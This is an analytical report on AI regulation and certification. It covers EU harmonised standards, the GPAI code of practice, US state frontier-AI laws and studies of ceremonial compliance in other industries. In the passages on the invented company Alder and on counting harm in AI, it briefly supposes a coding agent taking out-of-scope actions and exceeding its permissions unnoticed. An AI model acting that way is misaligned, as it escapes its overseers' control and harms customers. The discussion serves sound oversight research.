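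EN 18286 is a process standard, although its processes serve a legal result. Under the European Commission's checklist for assessing harmonised standards, requirements should normally cover a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The October 2025 draft has clauses on both competence and resources. The Commission presumably accepted such clauses because Article 17 requires a management system. An audit against the standard would still check procedures rather than test the product, even if the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

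### Who writes the standards

A citation gives a technical document legal force, so it matters who drafted it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot see how they use their influence. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, open the committees' minutes and working documents, and make consultants disclose which clients they represent.

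The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In the James Elliott case of 2016, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In the Public.Resource.Org case of 2024, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The Observatory reasoned that if standards are law, the public should also be able to follow how they are made.

The European Commission answered in February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard. It argued that minutes and experts' contributions never become law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. By the Commission's reasoning, the public gained a right to see EN 18286 in October 2026, when providers could already rely on it, and the discussions behind its wording remain closed.

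The Commission also told the complainant that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive minutes directly. However, it acknowledged to the Ombudsman that five officials from the AI Office unit overseeing the Act's implementation can open JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' online platform. The European Commission (2025) had earlier explained that minutes go onto that platform after each meeting, so the officials can evidently read them, even if the Commission keeps no copies. The platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not whom the expert works for.

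On industry's influence, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It added that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that developed EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning.

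These are reasonable points against the claim that large companies control the committee, but outsiders cannot check the most important one because the questionnaire results are on the closed platform. An "independent" may be a consultant whose clients include a technology company. The number of experts is also little evidence of who has the time to draft proposals and attend every meeting. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for their work on standards in all fields, but concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

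The Commission can better answer criticism of the standards' content. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation, and anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. A weak draft therefore has to get past several reviewers, though none of them can tell the public which company proposed a favourable exception.

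In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusion. She pointed out that the court had never decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and participant lists. Her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* followed on 27 November 2026, six weeks after EN 18286 gained legal effect.

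### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to have it. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and mitigate serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

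A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Companies may sign it or find another adequate way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

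The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, the first of which is to write a framework that closely resembles a lab safety policy. The developer must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable levels of risk, explain which it considers acceptable, and describe its safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as withholding the model or restricting access to it. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such rule. The developer still proposes the limit on acceptable risk, as Alder and Birch did, but must justify it to a regulator.

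Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) deals with responsibilities inside the company. The European Commission's report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), lists four kinds. Those responsible for risk oversight supervise how the company handles its risks, and risk owners manage the risks arising from their own work. Those responsible for support and monitoring help and challenge the risk owners. Those responsible for risk assurance check whether the whole arrangement works and report to the supervisors.

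These responsibilities largely follow the three lines of defence, with board oversight above them. Under the code, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or other core business that could create the risk. Anthropic's policy has no comparable rule for its Responsible Scaling Officer, so Commitment 8 goes further than that policy. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report focuses on how responsibilities are allocated because, according to the report, this is where clarification is most needed, and it includes a checklist for developers.

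The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, receives the framework and a report on each model. Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The public sees less, because developers need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

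### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California relies more on public disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security against theft and the dangers of using models internally. It must also cover how the developer incorporates national and international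 standards. A developer might cite ISO/IEC 42001 here, although SB 53 does not require a certificate.

Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer publishes a report summarising its risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use and reports critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. Critics have already alleged breaches. No government body has to approve the framework before a release.

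SB 53 therefore makes a developer's promises legally binding without setting how strong they must be. A developer must review its framework once a year, and may change it at other times if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later, as long as the model's release report was accurate. The public would learn of the change, but possibly too late to influence the decision.

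New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach. After amendments in 2026, it applies to developers above similar thresholds for computing power and revenue and requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the clearest limit on what a developer could decide for itself, but the final law dropped it.

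Illinois' SB 315 adds an outside audit, which the California and New York laws leave out. An auditor could compare the developer's framework with its dated test records and release decisions. These audits would have the same difficulties as certification, particularly if developers choose and pay their auditors. California's AB 1405 addresses one part of this problem with a public registry of AI auditors, though being listed is not evidence of competence.

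The federal government has favoured voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord's provisions on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee resemble parts of Commitment 8, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

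### Whether penalties discourage promises

If a company pays only for breaking the promises it has made, it can avoid the penalty by promising less. Suppose a developer considers promising outside testers four weeks with every new model. It expects commercial pressure to make it break the promise for one model in five, and thinks the authorities would discover and punish half of these breaches. With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost per model is:

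0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

In this invented example, the promise is worth making if it earns the developer $300,000 worth of trust per model. A fine of $15 million raises the expected cost to $1.5 million, which is more than that trust is worth. The developer could respond by keeping its promise every time, as legislators hope, or by replacing "four weeks" with "appropriate time", which costs much less than delaying a model. A larger fine can therefore produce a vaguer policy.

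For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the EU's 3 per cent would be $600 million. The fine alone is therefore a weak reason to rewrite a policy for California, though lawyers may also worry about lawsuits and embarrassing investigations.

Anthropic's record fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, the company dropped its unconditional promise of adequate safeguards and put many of its plans into its non-binding roadmap. A company that feared being legally held to its promises would make these changes. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and that might have led to the same changes without any law.

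Defenders of these laws reply that minimum content requirements and outside audits prevent such a retreat. Content requirements do stop a developer from omitting an awkward subject, such as thresholds under SB 53. The developer can still choose a high threshold or a loose safeguard, because the law requires it to describe its approach but sets no level of protection. The EU's code gives developers less discretion, since they have to justify their limits to the AI Office and act when a risk exceeds them.

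Audits alone are a weaker answer. If an auditor checks only whether a company kept its promises, a broken promise is more likely to be discovered. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 50 to 100 per cent doubles the expected cost of the same promise, so the company is more tempted to promise less. An audit helps with this problem only if the auditor can also judge whether the promises are strong enough, or if the law has already set a minimum.

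The Digital Omnibus contains a third answer, which applies when the AI Office investigates an AI system, such as a chatbot, whose provider also developed the underlying model. The provider can offer commitments to end the case, and the AI Office can make them binding. But according to the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office must reject commitments that cannot ensure effective compliance. This gives the provider a reason to promise enough, because a weak offer will not end the investigation.

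Promising less is also not always a loss. GovAI defended Anthropic's revised policy by arguing that honesty is better than commitments a company won't keep, and that argument applies here too. Promising less is riskier where the law accepts whatever a company writes, because competitors can then copy the least demanding policy and all of them will comply.

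## Ceremonial compliance and the results of certification in other industries

Vague promises in a safety policy are easy to spot, but it is harder to tell whether a company does what its documents describe and whether doing so makes anyone safer. AI developers have held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for only about two years, which is too short to provide much evidence. Other industries have followed similar standards for decades, and researchers have compared injuries and toxic emissions at companies that adopted the standards and companies that didn't.

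### How policy and practice come apart

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan gave the classic account of ceremonial compliance in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as departments and written procedures, because society regards them as signs of a properly run organisation. They called the underlying rules myths. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, and can do so even if the structures don't improve its work.

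A procedure that pleases outsiders may get in the way of the people who have to follow it. An organisation can respond by keeping the procedure on paper and letting staff carry on as before, which is known as decoupling. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations shaped mainly by such myths also reduce their internal coordination and control to maintain their legitimacy. This makes sense because a manager who inspects the work closely may discover the gap between procedure and practice and then have to do something about it.

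Meyer and Rowan contrasted these organisations with ones shaped mainly by the demands of production and exchange. If a foundry's castings crack, its customers leave, however good its paperwork is. Customers similarly test whether a frontier developer's chatbot is useful, but the developer's protections against a rare catastrophe could be useless for years before anyone noticed.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms of decoupling. In one, symbolic adoption, an organisation has a policy but doesn't carry it out. Suppose that Alder, the imaginary company that sells a coding agent, requires an engineer to review the agent's logs every week. Nobody reviews them, and the week before the audit someone signs off three months of reviews that never happened.

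In symbolic implementation, people carry out the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Alder's engineer might read the logs carefully every Monday and keep a complete file. But the logs record only what the agent does inside the customer's repository, and the review is meant to catch actions outside it, so the reviews don't make customers safer.

An auditor has a fair chance of catching the false signatures by comparing their dates with the system's record of who opened the logs. The useless review is much harder to catch, because the auditor has to know what the review is for and judge whether it could work. Bromley and Powell wrote about organisations under growing pressure to align their practices with their policies. More auditing should make neglected procedures rarer, but it may do little about procedures that people follow to no effect.

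A gap between policy and practice also doesn't prove that someone is cheating. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the company, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. At Alder, the sales team might promise customers a weekly review without telling the engineers. A fine could deter the manager who orders false signatures, but it would not help engineers who have never heard of the promise.

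### When the record replaces the work

Audits can also cause some of the problems they are meant to detect. Suppose Alder's engineer has four hours a week for the log review and spends three reading logs and one writing up the results. An auditor asks for fuller records, so the engineer now reads for two hours and writes for two. The file looks better at the next audit, but the review is worse, even though everyone has acted honestly.

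Some useful safety work leaves almost no record. An engineer may notice something strange in a log and ask a colleague why the agent requested a password. If Alder requires a form for such conversations, it will have evidence for the auditor, but staff may have fewer of them. When money is short, managers will also find unrecorded work easier to cut, because cutting it causes no nonconformity.

Records are still worth keeping, and staff who dislike paperwork may exaggerate how much careful work it displaces. The theory explains how certification could become ceremonial, but not how often it does. To find that out, researchers have to compare what happens to people at companies with and without a certificate.

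### The selection problem

Comparing injury rates at certified and uncertified factories is misleading. If the certified ones have fewer injuries, the certificate may have made them safer, or safe factories may have been more willing to apply for one. An invented example, in injuries per 100 workers a year, shows how much this selection problem can distort the comparison.

| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
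|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that certify | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Factories that do not | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |

After certification, the certified factories have a third fewer injuries than the others, but they were already safer before they applied. Their own injury rate is 20 per cent lower than before certification, but this figure also overstates the effect of certification, since injuries fell at the uncertified factories too, perhaps because the whole industry bought safer machines.

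A better method subtracts the change at the uncertified factories from the change at the certified ones:

−1.0 − (−0.5) = −0.5

Without certification, the certified factories would presumably have had 4.5 injuries per 100 workers. They had 4.0, so the estimated effect is a reduction in injuries of about 11 per cent. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Comparing changes at certified and uncertified sites assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. To make this more believable, researchers match each certified site with uncertified sites that resemble it, for instance in size and industry. One common technique is to estimate how likely each site was to seek certification, given its characteristics, and compare sites with similar probabilities. However, researchers can match sites only on characteristics in their data. If a new manager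 who cares about safety replaces the dangerous machines and applies for a certificate in the same year, researchers may wrongly attribute the effects of the manager's work to the certificate.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used this approach to study OHSAS 18001, a management system standard for health and safety at work that was the basis for today's ISO 45001. The study combined confidential records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on injuries at individual workplaces.

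The researchers found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, a selection effect. But certification itself also seems to have helped. After matching the workplaces and comparing the changes, the researchers estimated that it reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

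Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 requires procedures but does not set a level of safety. The result is therefore good evidence against the view that certifying a process always has no real effect. It is weaker than experimental evidence because employers chose whether to certify and also keep the records that the injury figures come from. A manager who wants a clean record for the auditor might discourage workers from reporting minor injuries.

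A buyer looking for a safe supplier can use the certificate even if it changed nothing, as long as safer firms are the ones that get it. A government considering compulsory certification needs to know the second figure, the improvement that certification causes, because a certificate that every firm must hold no longer distinguishes the firms that wanted it.

An average can also hide large differences between certificate holders. If all workplaces start with the same number of injuries, a 20 per cent reduction could mean that each improves by 20 per cent, or that half improve by 40 per cent and the rest don't improve. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, examined one possible source of such differences among 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. They compared the manufacturers' performance with what would normally be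 expected, and found that safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability improved after certification.

The gains were larger at firms whose operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that trouble at one step spread quickly to others. A plausible reason is that nobody in such a firm can see the whole operation, so written procedures help people coordinate. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose work is complex and tightly coupled, though software companies differ from manufacturers in many other ways.

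Standards on other subjects seem to affect injuries less. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied the quality management standard ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average earnings also grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

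The survival result is difficult to interpret, because a company that expects to close next year has little reason to seek a certificate this year. If weak companies without ISO 9001 closed while weak adopters survived, the other comparisons would understate the adopters' advantage, because the remaining companies without it would be unusually strong.

*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* examines ISO 9001 across 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. A 1 per cent increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04 per cent fall in its work injury rate. If the same relationship held for larger increases, doubling the certificates would be associated with an injury rate about 2.7 per cent lower. The proposed explanation is that some careless practices cause both defective products and accidents. The association was stronger in countries with weak legal protection of workers'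 rights, so private standards may have more effect where state protection is weak. But national totals can't show whether injuries fell at the certified firms, and a country that is gaining certificates may also be modernising its factories in other ways that reduce injuries.

OHSAS 18001 reduced injuries considerably more than ISO 9001 appears to have done. A management system should work best on the problem its managers set out to solve, so the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 on safety depends a good deal on the objectives each company chooses. Alder counts its agent's out-of-scope actions and tries to reduce them, but another company might use the same clauses to make its chatbot answer faster.

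### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The least favourable evidence concerns a programme that had no outside audit in its early years. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public's already poor opinion of the chemical industry worsened, and the share of people with a favourable view fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones.

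The industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes specified what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. For example, one code required companies to keep reducing waste and releases, but not by any particular amount. A company could meet it by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

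Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results, signed by their chief executives, to the association. No outside party had to verify these results. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

This might have worked anyway, because the association held thousands of meetings a year where companies could share good practices and embarrass the laggards, and managers might gradually have come to share the values in the codes. But a poor performer could also join for the good name and do nothing. King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen, since outsiders find it harder to identify the worst companies when every member displays the same badge.

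To test the two views, the two researchers used the Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories report their emissions of hazardous chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the official limits above which a company must report an accidental spill. The limit is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, including arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol.

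They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees, its line of business and the year. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type. This kept large plants from looking worse than small ones merely because of their size.

Selection into Responsible Care worked in the opposite direction from selection into OHSAS 18001. Firms were more likely to belong if they polluted more than others in their line of business, or were in a more polluting line of business. Members also tended to be larger and better known, and so had more to lose from the industry's bad name. A programme that requires no outside check may be most attractive to companies that need to improve their reputation.

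The table gives the estimated effect of membership on how fast firms and facilities improved each year relative to their industry. A negative number means slower improvement.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, members against non-members | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Firms, allowing for fixed differences | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Facilities, members against non-members | −0.021 | 0.008 |
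| Facilities, allowing for fixed differences | −0.009 | 0.021 |

The simple comparisons suggest that members improved more slowly. The effect was modest. For firms, it was about a ninth of the standard deviation of their yearly changes. The other two rows account for lasting differences between firms or facilities, such as unusual products, by comparing each with its own record. That comparison relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. These two estimates are therefore imprecise, and neither is statistically significant.

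The estimates still help show how much good the programme could have done. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is −0.150 to 0.010 for firms and −0.051 to 0.033 for facilities. The range for firms is hard to reconcile with a substantial benefit to members. King and Lenox draw much the same conclusion. They are cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it didn't make them better.

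The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years, but improvement accelerated mainly among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox compared the years before and after the programme began and found that the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members. A trade association could easily have presented the industry-wide fall as the success of its programme.

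King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it and pushed them to improve. If so, the programme helped the public, and a comparison between members and non-members would understate its benefits. Any study of this type has the same problem, because it uses the comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the programme.

The data raise other doubts. Members might have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. Emissions also tend to fall in jumps, when a factory installs new equipment. The models of relative improvement explain only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation between firms or facilities.

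Later research nevertheless supports the main finding. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To account for selection, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not otherwise affect its pollution. These help separate the effect of joining from differences between companies that join and those that don't. Members did not reduce their pollution compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme.

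The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and Responsible Care seems to have reduced these among its members. One possible reason is that accidents are expensive for the companies, costing the American chemical industry between $3 billion and $5 billion a year. Neighbours, by contrast, bear much of the harm from a factory's routine emissions.

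### What outside auditors added

According to King in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the chemical industry responded constructively to the research after some initial resistance. It changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification, and designed a system for helping and disciplining companies that failed to comply. King wrote that newer research "seems to suggest" that these changes had worked, as members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated.

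That conclusion was probably premature. The article he cites appeared in 2005, the year outside certification became mandatory, so it could hardly have measured the requirement's effects. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* follows 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compares the emissions of members and non-members before and after the change. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect.

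This counts against the view that an outside audit is enough to make a voluntary promise real. The distinction between the two forms of decoupling may explain this, since an audit can correct symbolic adoption without correcting symbolic implementation. Auditors can discover that a company has no programme for reducing waste and make it start one. But if the rules let the company decide how large the reduction should be, the auditors have no grounds to object when the programme achieves very little.

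Other explanations are possible. Plants may already have made the easy reductions by 2005, or the auditors may have been lenient towards the companies that paid them, as in the Gujarat experiment. An average of zero could also hide a real improvement at some plants.

OHSAS 18001 also leaves targets to the company, yet injuries fell at certified workplaces. The programmes probably had different results because they address different problems. Employers usually hear about an injury within hours, lose working time and sometimes pay compensation. They also know many ways to prevent injuries, such as putting guards on machines. A company that installs a safety management system therefore finds out quickly whether its procedures work and has a financial reason to fix those that don't. A chemical company that emits more than it needs to may hear nothing from the people who breathe the air. These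 differences fit the results for both injuries and chemical accidents, though no study has tested them against each other here.

### Sanctions and informed outsiders

King says effective self-regulation requires a way to punish companies that break the rules, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules as circumstances change. Punishment is difficult for a trade association because competition law limits how far rival companies may punish one another. Associations therefore often need to rely on the power of a government or a campaign group.

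The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. Few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act if persuasion failed. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

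Based on this comparison, King and Lenox propose that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". Outsiders are less likely to protect a friend or damage a rival, but they also need enough information to judge performance, which can be the harder condition to meet. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because American law made factories publish their emissions, and they note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

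A certification body has some power over a company because it can suspend the company's certificate, but how much it knows depends on what the company measures and shows it. Where the law requires companies to publish a measure of harm, researchers, journalists and neighbours can check whether a certified company does better than others. Without such a measure, they can only check whether it has a certificate. The results from Responsible Care after 2005 suggest that audits and penalties may still achieve little if no rule sets a minimum standard for the outcome.

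### Counting harm in AI

Most of this evidence concerns harms that are frequent, easy to count and tied to a particular place. Some AI problems are similar. Before Alder introduced its controls, it expected five out-of-scope actions a month, and a researcher could compare that figure with other companies' figures. The serious harms that lab safety policies address are much harder to study this way.

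The difficulty is partly arithmetic. Suppose that uncertified companies have *N* incidents and that certification reduces the number by 20 per cent, the same as for injuries under OHSAS 18001. An equally large certified group would have 0.8*N*. The difference is 0.2*N*, and chance alone makes it vary by about the square root of 1.8*N*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance, the difference must be about 2.8 times as large as that variation:

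0.2*N* = 2.8 × √(1.8*N*), so *N* ≈ 350

At a rate of five injuries per 100 workers a year, 70 uncertified factories with 100 workers each would produce 350 injuries in a year. Twelve companies like Alder, with no controls, would produce about as many out-of-scope actions in six months. But if frontier developers each had one serious incident every ten years, a group of ten would take 350 years to reach 350 incidents. That is too long to wait to learn whether certification prevents catastrophes, and the harm from that many would hardly be tolerable.

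Researchers also need similar companies without a certificate for comparison, but few remain because many of the largest AI companies already hold one for ISO/IEC 42001. Researchers could instead compare products within a certificate's scope with products outside it, but the same engineers may work on both and apply what they learn from one to the other.

The effects of certification are also hard to measure in information security, and AI has the same problem. A company may never discover that someone has stolen its data, whereas workplace injuries are usually noticed. Suppose a company suffers ten breaches a year and discovers five. It then adopts ISO/IEC 27001, improves its monitoring, and suffers eight breaches a year, of which it discovers six. Its known breaches have risen even though the actual number has fallen by a fifth. In a study based on reported breaches, the standard would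 appear to have made security worse, while a company that stopped looking for breaches would appear to have improved.

The same error can occur with AI incidents. An agent that exceeds its permissions may leave no sign in its developer's records, and better logs will reveal more incidents. Harm can also occur far from the company. An injured worker is usually on the employer's premises and can complain to a manager or a union, but someone harmed by another person's misuse of a model may not know that a model was involved.

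Researchers would therefore have to measure whether safeguards against rare dangers work, instead of waiting to count disasters. Alder could ask someone outside the team to hide 20 records of out-of-scope actions in the logs without warning the engineer who reviews them. Finding 18 would be some evidence that the review works, while finding none would show that it was only ceremonial, even if it had been signed every week. The exercise takes little effort and could be repeated after each change to the product, but it covers only the kinds of action somebody thought to plant.

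## Whether fixed procedures make research rigid, and how labs keep flexibility

Planting records in Alder's logs takes an hour or two, but each such check adds a step between an engineer's idea and a finished product. Critics of written safety procedures worry that these steps will add up until researchers spend their time following procedures and stop trying anything unusual.

### How a procedure can hold research back

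The simplest problem with fixed procedures is that they take time. Suppose an experiment on a new model takes ten days and its safety review takes two, for a total of 12 days. If AI tools shorten the experiment to one day and the review still takes two, the total falls to three days. The experiment is now ten times faster, but the whole process is only four times faster, and the review's share of the time has risen from a sixth to two thirds. An unchanged review rule that nobody minded in 2023 can therefore become the main obstacle in 2026.

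According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR got the figure from informal polls and interviews, so it may well be too high, but even a much smaller gain would make the delay from a fixed review period more noticeable.

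A procedure can also influence which experiments people choose. A review form written for last year's projects is easy to complete for a similar project. A researcher with an unusual idea has to explain why many of the questions don't apply, and may decide to do a familiar project instead. Quality management tries to make results consistent, which suits a factory that makes identical parts. Research depends partly on attempts that mostly fail, so a system that reduces variation may also prevent some discoveries. A company would find this effect hard to detect because it has no record of the experiments researchers decided not to propose.

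Anthropic's first policy required safety tests every three months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this interval forced teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly or improving their methods. The first policy also fixed details such as how much computing power testers should use for elicitation, and the company found that such details can become outdated as research advances.

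When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late because it had used the extra time to get better performance out of the model, which made the results more reliable. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. In both cases, following the policy more strictly would have produced worse evidence about safety. Anthropic gave these examples while arguing for looser rules, so it had a reason to choose them, but they are plausible.

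There is less sign that written procedures have held back the development of more capable models. Anthropic has had a lab safety policy since 2023 and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic also reported that it had put the safeguards of its third safety level in place without an unreasonable burden on its operations. Progress might have been faster still without any procedures, and the certificate may not cover research. But the faster rise in scores is hard to reconcile with the claim that procedures bring frontier research close to a standstill.

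### Procedures that help and procedures that only constrain

After its agent changed code in the wrong repository, Alder set its release software to reject any change to the agent's credentials that came without a risk assessment. A badly designed check might have displayed only "Form 7 missing". If an engineer didn't know what the form was for, and the one manager who could grant an exception was on holiday, she might have typed "no risk" in every box.

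The message could instead describe the earlier accident, list the repositories that the new credential would open, and name a colleague who can approve an exception the same day. The engineer could also propose a better question if one no longer fits the product. Researchers who study organisations call a procedure enabling if it helps people do their work and fix problems, and coercive if it serves mainly to force compliance. Alder's rule is equally strict in both versions, but it is more enabling in this one. So the number of procedures at a company is a poor guide to how much they will frustrate its researchers.

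This reply to the rigidity argument is persuasive when the people who follow a rule share its purpose, but less so when they have a reason to want a particular result. A team whose launch depends on a test may sincerely come to believe that the test is too hard. If the procedure lets the team improve the test, the team can also use it to make the test easier.

It helps to separate guidance on how to do something from limits on what anyone may do. Experts should revise guidance, such as how to draw out a model's abilities, as they learn. Limits, such as a ban on releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, should be hardest to change when somebody most wants to change them. A company's tests will go out of date if it fixes its methods as firmly as its limits, but limits that are as easy to revise as methods will do little to restrain a company in a hurry.

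### Reviews that follow the calendar

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has an outside audit about once a year and renews the certificate every three years. AI changes a great deal in that time. One common measure of progress is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a study in which this figure grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which works out to a doubling about every four and a half months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put the doubling time at roughly four months.

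If the length doubles every four months, it grows after *t* months by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/4:

After 12 months: 2³ = 8

After 36 months: 2⁹ = 512

A system that could complete one-hour tasks when its developer received the certificate would manage eight-hour tasks a year later and 512-hour tasks, or nearly 13 working weeks, when the certificate expired after three years. The three-year figure is a long extrapolation and depends heavily on the doubling time, as the table shows.

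| Time between reviews | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |

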